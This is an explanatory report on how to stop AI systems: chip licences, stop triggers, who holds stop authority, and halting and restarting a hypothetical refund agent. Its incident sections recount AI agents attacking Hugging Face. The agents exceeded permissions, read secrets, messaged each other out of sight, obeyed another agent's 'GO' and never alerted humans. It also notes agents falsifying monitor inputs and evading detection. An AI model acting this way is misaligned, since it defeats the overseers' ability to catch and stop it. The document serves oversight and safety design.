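Most of the useful decisions come before release. Barnett and colleagues find no technological obstacle to limiting who can use a model or to restricting the publication of dangerous models. Protecting weights against theft would take significant effort. They also consider models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes, but neither has a working prototype.

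### Chips that run only under licence

Every copy of a model has to run on some processor, so an off-switch inside the processor could, in principle, stop a model even when nobody can recall its weights. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead man's switch, in which the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. A chip that instead waited for an "off" command would be easy to defeat, because its owner could disconnect it.

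This permission is a digital licence, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another licence. In a RAND proposal that Ansari discusses, an unlicensed chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

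*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of chip licensing, which would need only new firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. When the chip starts, it checks for a licence and verifies that the file names the right chip, that the regulator's digital signature is genuine and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. The chip then records the licence as used and counts down its allowance. At zero, it halts and checks for another licence.

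Petrie's later design puts the check into the chip's circuits. A chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each responsible for an essential function such as addition or data routing. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero operations. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authorising body, and that body returns a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature, raises its allowance and then subtracts one for each operation. If the allowance runs out, the block stops performing its function and the chip's calculations go wrong.

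An attacker would have to defeat most of these blocks without damaging the chip, whereas attackers in computer security usually need to find only one weakness. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of the chip.

With either design, a regulator can stop a chip by letting its licence run out. The licence works like a sunset clause, except that it expires after a set amount of computing rather than on a calendar date, so the stop can be slow. One of Petrie's example licences allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last almost six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second. At £8,000 a minute, the faulty refund agent could in theory pay out about £67 million in that time.

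Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but a broken connection or a fault at the licensing body would then do more damage to owners who weren't meant to be stopped. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, to leave time to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried to the site. Under the firmware design, owners might also hoard licences to prepare for a halt. A regulator could respond by asking for proof that they had used their earlier licences before issuing more. Chip licences are therefore better suited to stolen hardware, or to a danger that develops over weeks, than to a sudden emergency.

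### How close the chip designs are

In 2024 Petrie thought that a proof of concept for the firmware version might take three months and that chipmakers could deploy it within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. Petrie expected a sturdier hardware version to take two to four years.

Ansari is more cautious, rating both built-in off-switches and the remote disabling of chips as "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. This is the third of four ratings, after "currently deployable" and "near-term" and before "speculative". Estimates that Ansari cites suggest such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Barnett and colleagues give controls built into chips their lowest readiness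 rating.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different levels of security. Firmware might stop a company that wants to avoid paperwork, but a determined owner with physical access could attack the chip directly. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of opponent. Commercial firms will mostly look for software flaws, which existing protections can largely address. Well-funded criminal or other private groups could measure a chip's power use to extract secrets, or disturb its voltage so that it skips a check. A state could open up individual chips and rewire them. Even a state couldn't do this economically to thousands of chips, so Ansari worries more about a hidden flaw planted during design or manufacture, since it would affect every chip in a production run.

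Ansari also doubts Petrie's figure of 40,000 transistors per block. Payment cards and terminals need extra circuitry to resist these attacks, and 40,000 transistors looks tight once that circuitry is included. Petrie's blocks would use so little of the chip that there appears to be room for larger ones, but the extra protection would make the design harder and more expensive.

Chip controls may not need perfect security. Ansari compares them with international nuclear inspections, which aim to make cheating detectable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also proposes chips that need periodic authorisation, claims only that such measures would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, without replacing export controls. That is a reasonable goal for export policy, but if the off-switch were the last defence against a dangerous model, even a fairly small number of unlocked chips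 could matter.

### The objections to a switch in the chip

Nvidia makes most of the processors in question and has strongly opposed kill switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., calls them a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. He compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. He also lists current uses of Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems.

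Petrie's analysis supports part of this objection. Someone who stole the key that signs the licences could issue unlimited permission to run, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key could disable the chips for good. Petrie would give each batch of chips its own key, store backups in different places and require several organisations to cooperate before anyone could use the keys. These precautions reduce the danger, but they create critical infrastructure that somebody has to protect for as long as the chips are in use.

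Reber's argument against secret backdoors is less relevant, because the owner would know about Petrie's licences and apply for them. Reber's hospital example is stronger, because a licence that covers a whole chip stops everything on it, whether that is a dangerous model or software that reads medical scans. Petrie hopes that later designs could license particular models or tasks, which would help.

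A government could also abuse the power to switch off other people's computers. Only a few countries control the production of advanced chips, and Ansari expects the countries that import them to resist giving those producers a remote off-switch. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI inspections, can't shut down a country's nuclear plants remotely, so Ansari rates remote disabling as politically "speculative", the lowest rating on the scale. Requiring several governments to agree before a shutdown might make remote disabling more acceptable, but it would also slow the shutdown, and nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

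According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Nvidia said they did not. Even the suspicion of a backdoor can hurt sales, so Nvidia's public opposition to kill switches serves its commercial interest, though that doesn't make its security arguments wrong.

Chips already sold are perhaps the hardest problem. Nobody can add security blocks to a finished processor, so older chips would keep working without a licence until they wore out or became too slow to be useful. New firmware could reach some of them, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel the update or make it a condition of buying more chips, and that manufacturers could tie it to the warranty. An owner who had smuggled the chips would have little reason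 to comply.

Nvidia has moved towards tracking its chips but not disabling them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies their chips' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

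Neither measure would let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, plans to go further in 2027. His proposal would require licences for advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

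## What should trigger a stop, and who should be able to order it?

A stop point has no effect unless somebody decides to use it. Perez asks four questions about every stop: what means of stopping exist, who has authority to use them, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree.

When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, nobody doubted that it had the means to cut off access, but the other three questions were in dispute. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. According to Perez, the dispute was mainly about who should make the final decision on the models' safety.

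Perez finds that AI agents make it harder to decide what should trigger a stop and who should be able to order it, because the company running the system mostly judges the evidence against itself, and knowledge of the danger is split among the developer, the deployer and the users.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example for the refund agent | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
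| Measured threshold | More than 60 refunds in a minute | Can act within seconds, without anyone's judgement | Catches only what somebody thought to measure |
| Monitor alarm | A separate program flags refunds that don't match the orders | Can catch behaviour that nobody listed in advance | Raises false alarms, and the agent may falsify what the monitor reads |
| User report | A customer says that the agent refunded the wrong person | People notice effects that don't appear in the logs | May reach someone who cannot act on it |
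| Outside notice | The payment company reports a wave of suspicious refunds | Doesn't depend on the shop's own vigilance | Usually arrives after the harm has begun |
| Legal order | A regulator tells the shop to suspend refunds | Binds a company that would rather continue | Is often slow, and the regulator may know little about the system |

OpenAI's technical report describes several warning signs that appeared before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a company server and reaching the internet without permission. The team's observation was equivalent to a user report, but its importance was not clear to the managers who handled a related security incident in early July. They had the server rebuilt, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

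Public notice from outside also failed to alert OpenAI at first. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July, after an alarm on its own network.

Some of the agents refused to join the attack, but none of them alerted a human, as Congressman Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company.

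OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works, but they were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors it used in the investigation with hindsight, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

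### Why slow drift sets off none of them

The refund rate that rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month can do so without setting off any trigger in the table. The agent never comes near 60 refunds a minute, and each refund is plausible when a monitor checks it on its own. Customers who receive money they weren't owed have no reason to complain, the payment company sees only a slightly busier account, and a regulator has no incident to investigate.

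*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the controls that AI developers describe for their internal coding agents. Reviewers check each change to the software separately, so nobody sees how far the changes together have loosened the rules. Several standard methods of accident analysis don't help either, because they start from a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

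A threshold can catch drift if it measures total change from a fixed starting point. Suppose the shop records a refund rate of 4 per cent in January and sets a limit of 6 per cent, which the rate reaches in September. A rule against rises of more than half a point in a month would have missed this gradual rise. But a batch of fragile kettles could also push the rate to 6 per cent, so the limit should probably trigger a review before a halt.

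The absence of alarms may become less reassuring as systems improve. Perez cites an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that a more capable system could predict which misbehaviour people would detect and engage only in the kinds they would miss. A fall in reported incidents could then mean that the danger had become harder to detect.

### Where the time goes

In August 2026, members of Congress sent OpenAI a list of questions, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). They asked separately when the agent had reached the internet, when OpenAI had learned of the incident and when it had fully stopped the agent. The delay between the start of the harm and the end of a stop has four parts:

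- Detection ends when a person or a program raises an alarm.
- Verification ends when people know whether the alarm is real.
- Decision ends when someone with authority orders a stop.
- Execution ends when every part of the system that should halt has halted.

OpenAI's timeline shows how long detection, verification and decision can take. The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The alarm came eight days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Verification and decision together took about five and a half hours, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, including access keys, from an OpenAI store and took full control of one of the machines running their test environment.

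The shutdown took ten more days. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models. They then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

Faster alarms shorten only the time it takes to notice a problem. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that, after the attack, a serious signal will now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This wouldn't have helped OpenAI on 27 June, when detection and verification both worked but the decision was wrong. OpenAI's security software flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using a company server to exchange messages. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

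### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since set a time limit for verifying alerts. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. But the rule is part of OpenAI's monitoring of its own research and internal use, so it doesn't guarantee the shop that anyone will stop a faulty refund agent within half an hour.

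An agent that takes 20 irreversible actions a minute would also take 600 during the 30 minutes people spend checking the alarm. For the refund agent, that would mean £24,000 in wrong payments, at a rate too low to trip a limit of 60 refunds a minute. If the notification also takes its full 30 minutes, the number of actions doubles to 1,200.

The figure of 20 a minute is illustrative but not extreme. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents over a weekend. Spread over 48 hours, that is about six a minute, or 180 in half an hour. Many were probably harmless probing, and the agents may have worked in much faster bursts. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act.

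OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the end goal.

OpenAI also told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The quotation comes from a Reuters account of the company's letter, published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. Casar dates the letter to 31 August 2026. He replied on 2 September that it was insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs of the attack.

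### When a probable false alarm still justifies a stop

An automatic shutdown will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the alarm is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose one check in 1,000 happens during an emergency. The monitor detects 99 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other checks. 100,000 checks would give the following results.

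| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 99 | 1 |
| No emergency | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. The monitor makes few mistakes, but emergencies are so rare that most of its alarms are still false.

A stop can be worthwhile even at these odds. Suppose a needless stop costs $2 million and a missed emergency costs $100 million. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, stopping is cheaper on average when:

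p × $100m > (1 − p) × $2m

Stopping costs less on average than ignoring an alarm when p, the probability that the alarm is real, is above 2/102, or about 2 per cent. At 9 per cent, ignoring an alarm costs about $9 million on average and stopping costs $1.8 million, so the operator should stop even though the alarm is probably false.

The calculation assumes that a stop prevents the whole $100 million loss. A late or incomplete stop prevents less, and if it prevents less than about a fifth of the loss, stopping at these odds costs more than it saves.

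The result also depends on how common emergencies are. If only one check in 10,000 coincides with an emergency, about 1 per cent of alarms are real, and an automatic stop costs more than it saves on average. The operator could then look for a more accurate monitor or a cheaper kind of stop, such as holding refunds in a queue while staff investigate. If a needless pause costs only $100,000, pausing saves money on average whenever more than about one alarm in a thousand is real.

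The same figures can be used to decide whether to verify an alarm before stopping an agent. If staff always judge correctly but need 30 minutes, waiting is better only if less than about a fifth of the damage would happen in that time. An agent that could do all its damage in an hour, at a steady rate, would do half of it while they checked, so they should stop it first and investigate afterwards.

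False alarms also affect the people who receive them, and the $2 million doesn't include that effect. Perez notes that people's attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs intervention. Responders who have dismissed ten false alarms may dismiss the eleventh, much as Knight Capital's staff ignored their automated emails. An automatic pause doesn't depend on a responder's attention, but managers may raise its threshold or switch it off after enough needless interruptions.

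### Who should hold the power?

Letting anyone present order a stop can make it happen sooner. A customer, like a rider on an escalator, may be the first to notice a danger, such as the refund agent paying the wrong people. But if any customer could shut the agent down, a prankster or a competitor could too, and honest customers may mistake an unwelcome answer for a malfunction.

California's rules for oil refineries offer a compromise. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Perez contrasts this with US federal law, which only lets employees refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. The shop could do the same as California by giving every employee a direct line to a duty manager who can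 suspend refunds.

Trained staff know the system, can be on duty at all hours, and understand which kind of stop is safe. Yet training and a clear duty are not enough. In aviation, pilots rarely make a go-around even when one is required, and Perez reports that the industry has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Staff may also trust an automated system too much, or fear blame for an expensive false alarm. A company that relies on them should promise not to punish a stop made in good faith.

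Executives can make decisions that are too costly for a duty manager to make, such as closing a profitable service for weeks, and they can direct several departments at once. But they are harder to reach outside working hours, and they are accountable for the revenue that a stop would cost. Perez observes that whoever profits from a system's continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt it.

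Published safety policies are often vague about who can order a stop. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic developer, reconstructed from such policies and other public documents. They found a named person or body who could widen a model's use, but nobody named who could narrow or pause it. Companies may have settled this privately, but outsiders can't check. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

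Outside evaluators have no sales to protect, and a specialist group may understand a model better than a regulator does. Their weakness is limited access. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. According to Casar, they had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Evaluators who arrive after an incident are too late to stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding evaluators inside their companies, which could help, but Perez points out that these proposals concern the pace of development, not stopping systems already in use. It is also unclear who would compensate the shop if an evaluator stopped its agent by mistake. Evaluators could start with the power to recommend a stop and require the company to answer in writing.

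Employees who think their company has ignored a danger have few options. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on models until independent oversight existed.

Regulators can force an unwilling company to stop a system, and can order several companies to act at once. According to a statement quoted by the news site Common Dreams, the government cannot depend on private companies to decide whether to disable a dangerous model. But a regulator will usually know less about the system than its developer does. An official order can affect millions of users, and a government might use the power for political reasons. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a transparent legal process based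 on technical facts.

Older safety laws limit this power in different ways. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close a plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order for up to sixty days when going to court is impracticable. A temporary order suits AI emergencies because officials can act quickly but must justify a longer stop later. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to require the withdrawal of AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), while a bill to create an American equivalent was still in committee.

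Each of these groups can have the authority to order a different kind of stop. The shop could let any employee pause refunds, the duty manager suspend the whole agent, and the board decide whether to withdraw it. An automatic limit would restrict the agent in the minutes before any of them noticed a problem.

### Checking who gave the order

The system has to recognise whoever holds the power to stop it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), cited by Perez, explains why an agent obeyed a stranger's order to shut itself down. The agent judged who owned it mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation, without any further check.

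Orders to continue need checking too. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent held off running unauthorised code on the company's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

A program outside the model should therefore verify these commands using something harder to copy than a name, such as a staff login or a physical security key. The shop should also keep a record of each command so that it can later find out who stopped the agent and why.

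The proof required for a command should depend on the damage a false one could do. The stranger's instructions combined a shutdown, which the owner could have reversed, with deleting files and transferring control, which were far more dangerous. A shop could let any employee with an ordinary login pause the agent, but require two managers to approve deleting data or turning refunds back on. The shop also needs a way to pause the agent without the login system, because the same fault could disable both the login and the agent's normal controls.

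## What must happen between the stop order and a safe restart?

When a manager stops the refund agent, complaints keep arriving, some payments are already on their way, and customers still expect an answer. The law gives little guidance on handling these. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to resume. Most practical guidance comes from researchers and engineers.

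### From limiting access to a full procedure

O'Brien and colleagues offered an early framework in 2023, adapted from the way companies respond to cyberattacks. It has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. During execution, the developer first contains the harm and then repairs its cause. For example, if somebody uses a model to design a pathogen, the developer would close the account, then change the model so that it no longer gives such help. The framework covers only models that the developer itself serves to users, and its measures mostly restrict access, which doesn't resolve tasks an agent has left half finished.

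Later work extended the framework. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) made it one of several layers of defence, supported by continuous logging and thresholds set in advance. *AIR* (2026) builds incident response into an AI agent's working loop. After each step, the software checks whether the agent has caused an incident. If so, the agent contains and repairs the damage, then helps write a rule to prevent similar incidents. Because the agent carries out the repair, this approach suits honest mistakes better than deliberate resistance. If a system has escaped control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) requires responders to end its ability to operate freely before recovery begins.

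Carlucci and colleagues start from the danger that other systems come to depend on an agent so heavily that nobody can stop it safely. They derive three requirements:

- Nothing in the deployment may prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any time.
- If such a dependency appears anyway, the developer must restore the ability to stop before the agent takes any further action that affects safety.
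- If the dependency has already caused losses, the developer must halt the agent by another route, such as cutting its network or credentials, and redesign the system before using it again.

Suppose the shop's checkout starts using the refund agent to judge whether customers are trustworthy. Stopping the agent would then stop sales, so under the second requirement the shop would have to suspend refunds until the checkout could work without the agent. That is a lot of disruption for a small convenience. Carlucci and colleagues wrote the requirements for coding agents inside an AI developer, and an ordinary business might reasonably apply them only to agents that could do serious harm.

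For the refund agent, a workable procedure has nine steps:

1. Refuse new work. Hold incoming complaints in a queue that the agent cannot read.
2. Cut the agent's power to act, starting with its payment credential.
3. Copy the logs, the agent's memory and the state of its tasks.
4. Sort the in-flight tasks and deal with each group.
5. Switch to the fallback.
6. Tell customers, staff and the payment company.
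7. Confirm that everything has halted.
8. Investigate the cause.
9. Restart in stages.

Different people can work on steps 3 to 7 at the same time, but copying the evidence has to start before anyone corrects a task, because each correction overwrites some of it. A cooperative agent can help by saving its current state, reporting that it has paused and waiting for explicit permission to resume. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* counts all three as safe behaviour. The shop should still carry out the steps itself, in case the agent does not.

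### Sorting 400 in-flight tasks

Suppose the shop stops the agent at 14:00 with 400 tasks in flight, each about a £40 refund. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Tasks | Position at 14:00 | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | 210 | The complaint is waiting and the agent has decided nothing | Moves it to the fallback and removes it from the agent's queue |
| Reversible | 80 | The agent has approved the refund in the shop's own records, and nobody outside knows | Cancels the approval and reviews the complaint again |
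| Half-done | 45 | The program has sent a payment request but has no answer on record | Asks the payment company what happened before doing anything else |
| Irreversible | 65 | The money has gone, but the order record or the customer's email is unfinished | Records the payment, finishes the paperwork and checks whether the refund was right |

A task counts as "reversible" only if everything it changed can be restored exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for this: there must be a full record of the earlier state, the person restoring it must be able to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. The 80 approvals meet all three. If the agent had already emailed a customer to promise the money, that task would fail the third condition and belong with the half-done ones.

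Even when a change is reversible, undoing it can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file after someone else had also changed it. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original text but erased the other person's changes. Merging the versions kept those changes when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. The shop should therefore cancel the 80 approvals one by one, because restoring the whole order database to its state at 13:00 would also delete every order placed since then.

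The shop can't tell from its own records which of the 45 half-done tasks went through. Suppose it asks the payment company, which replies that it has paid 28, never received 12 and is still processing 5. The shop marks the 28 as paid, returns the 12 to the queue and leaves the 5 alone until it has a final answer. If it had sent all 45 requests again, it could have paid 28 customers twice, at a cost of £1,120, and possibly also the 5 whose payments were still being processed.

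A stop can leave a task half done across several systems. For example, the agent may have paid a customer £40 for a broken kettle and cancelled the order, but not told the warehouse to expect the kettle. *POLAR* (2026) traces a common remedy to the saga, a database method that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. The designer splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If the job fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Here it would reinstate the order, which is easy, and then ask the customer to return the £40, which the customer may not do.

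*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through screens and menus, treats a completed financial settlement as irreversible. Its rollback screen must mark the effects that rollback cannot undo, so that nobody mistakes a partial repair for a complete one. Deleting the agent's memory of a payment doesn't reverse the payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world, and the operator fully controls only the beliefs.

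Including the 28 payments that turned out to have gone through, the shop cannot reverse 93 refunds, worth £3,720 in total. It has to decide which were mistakes and whether recovering £40 is worth a dispute with a customer.

People will disagree about which group a task belongs in, so the shop should settle the rules beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a register of 536 agent tools, graded by how far their effects could be undone. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the grades with help from an AI system, the new grades matched the draft in 75 cases and were stricter in 67. The comparison doesn't show which grades were right, but it does show how much they depend on assumptions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as telling an outsider.

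The sorting also depends on records made while the agent was working. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined. Most systems did not record which decisions and outside effects followed from each piece of stored information, so nobody could later list what needed repair. Yet 79 per cent of respondents to a business survey cited in *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reversed an agent's action.

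### Work that outlives the agent

Scheduled jobs are one of three kinds of work that remain in place after the agent's program ends. A scheduled job is an instruction, stored outside the program, to run something at a set time. If the agent has scheduled a retry of failed refunds for 18:00, the retry will start even if the agent is no longer running. The shop has to disable the job in the scheduler.

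Queued messages are requests one program has left for another to collect. Many queues deliver a message again if the recipient stops before confirming receipt, which protects against lost work but can cause a refund to be issued more than once. The shop should pause delivery and keep the messages. Deleting them would lose genuine complaints, and leaving delivery on would send the agent the whole backlog as soon as it restarted.

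Sub-agents are agents that the first agent started, perhaps to check photographs of broken goods. They may run on different machines with their own credentials. When an agent has exceeded its permissions, Carlucci and colleagues require the developer to revoke any credentials derived from the agent's, remove accounts it created and restore the settings it changed. The same steps are useful after any stop.

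They also list ways in which a correct stop order can fail:

- The agent keeps working with a credential it stored before the shop changed its permissions.
- The order reaches the wrong copy of the agent, or the right copy has moved to another machine.
- The stop arrives after the agent has deleted an old record but before it has written the new one.
- The halted program was holding a lock, which reserves a shared record for one user, and nobody else can now open that record.

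A language model generated about 250 such scenarios, which Carlucci and colleagues checked and then condensed with the help of a second model. The scenarios are possibilities, with no estimate of how often each occurs, but most are familiar faults in ordinary computing, so organizations have good reason to test for them.

To confirm the halt, the shop should look for effects outside the agent. It can try a harmless request with the old credential and check that the payment company refuses it. It can also compare the payment company's list of refunds with its own, and search for running programs and scheduled jobs that belong to the agent. It must keep watching until any remaining scheduled job would have run, which could take a week if one runs every Sunday.

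### Why a restart can pay people twice

Developers often build agents with a framework, ready-made software that saves progress at checkpoints so that a halted agent can continue. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five of these frameworks and found that no two behaved alike on resuming. CrewAI repeated completed work, although its documentation said it wouldn't. LlamaIndex Workflows also repeats some steps, but its documentation discloses this and tells developers to make those steps safe to run twice. LangGraph didn't repeat finished work after an orderly interruption, but it did after Khan killed the program abruptly.

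The choice between an abrupt and a controlled stop therefore also affects the restart. If the shop has to cut the agent off mid-task, it should assume that the saved progress is unreliable and check every task against the payment company's records.

Khan also had several processes resume the same paused task at once. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the action that was supposed to happen once. Two employees who both click "resume" on a £40 refund could therefore send £80. Khan's remedy is a shared record in which the first process claims the task, and the software then blocks the others.

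Payment systems have a similar protection, called an idempotency key. The program attaches a unique reference to each refund, and if the same reference arrives again, the payment company returns the first result without paying a second time. This works only if the agent reuses the original reference. If it restarts the task from the beginning and creates a new reference, the payment company will treat the request as a new refund.

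*ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent, which would catch some of these cases. After a restart, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the agent is repeating an action, the software returns the recorded result. If the request has changed in substance, such as having a different recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly approves a new course. The check might wrongly classify a legitimate second refund as a repeat if a customer bought two kettles and both broke, since the recipient and amount would be the same.

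Checks and approvals can also become outdated. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an agent's saved state does not restore the outside world to match. A customer whose complaint was waiting at 14:00 may since have recovered the money through a bank. The agents in *When Users Change Their Mind* struggled with much smaller changes, so starting each waiting complaint afresh is safer than letting the agent continue its earlier reasoning.

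### What takes over

The fallback can be an older model, another supplier or people. Each may be worse prepared than it looks.

An older model may interpret the same instructions differently. If the current model writes a £40 refund as 4,000 (in pence) and the older one writes it as 40 (in pounds), a program that reads the number as pence will pay 40p. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a model upgrade can leave monitors adjusted to the previous model's behaviour. A sudden return to an older model could do the same. As with any rollback, the older version may also have the same fault.

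People are the most flexible fallback, but the shop may not have enough of them. The agent normally handles 2,000 complaints an hour. If a person needs five minutes for each, matching that rate would take about 167 people. A team of ten could handle 120 an hour, or 6 per cent. Staff who have spent a year watching an agent work may also have forgotten the exceptions in the refund policy, and the shop may have closed their payment accounts. O'Brien and colleagues note that in some fields, relying on a fallback could be riskier than limiting the use of AI in the first place.

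Gartner's *First Take*, written for companies worried about a government-ordered shutdown, recommends putting a program between the agent and its model so the company can switch suppliers. An agent wired directly to one supplier fails when that supplier goes offline. The advice is sound for an outage, but a person should approve any switch after a deliberate stop, because the new model would follow the same bad instructions as the old one.

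A second supplier may also depend on the same infrastructure as the first. Two AI companies can rent machines from the same cloud, and an order or failure that closes the cloud's data centre will stop both. The shop needs to find out where each service runs, and whether its own switching program runs there too. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends in ITPro that businesses list where they use AI models, which suppliers each process relies on, and what data and systems are connected to them.

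Even an independent supplier may lack spare capacity. Suppose one supplier serves 40 per cent of a market and three others serve 20 per cent each. If the largest stops and its customers divide evenly among the rest, each remaining supplier's load rises by two-thirds. If each can take on only a quarter more than its normal load, together they can absorb 15 of the 40 points, leaving a quarter of the whole market without service. A shop with a rarely used account could be among the last to be served, because suppliers cap requests by account.

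Offering a reduced service is often the safest choice. The shop could acknowledge every complaint, have its ten employees handle the urgent ones, and hold the rest. Delayed refunds annoy customers, but the shop can still pay them later.

### Telling people what has stopped

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to sort their customers in advance and first contact those whose systems protect people's safety. Developers should explain the problem and the available replacements. Other business customers and individual users can follow, and a public announcement may be enough for individuals. The developer might also owe refunds or service credits. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that service contracts include exceptions to any promise of constant availability, so that the promise doesn't push a developer to restart a dangerous model.

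The shop should tell the payment company early, because the company can block late requests and help sort the half-done tasks. Customers need to know whether the shop has received their complaint and when they will hear more. The shop should also ask them not to resubmit it, since duplicates would make the backlog harder to sort.

### How a stop can destroy the evidence

Investigators need to know what the agent read, what the model returned and what the program did next. Some of this information exists only in the machine's working memory and is lost when the power goes off. Cloud systems may delete a temporary machine, logs included, as soon as its program ends. Revoking a credential can lock investigators out of the account the agent used. Deleting the weights, one of the most drastic measures in O'Brien and colleagues' framework, prevents anyone from testing the model again.

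Checkpoints preserve some of this, but their designers usually had recovery in mind. Wu and colleagues examined 12 checkpoint systems and sorted them by what they save:

| What the checkpoint covers | What investigators get | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's records | Conversation, task progress, results so far | Files and running programs |
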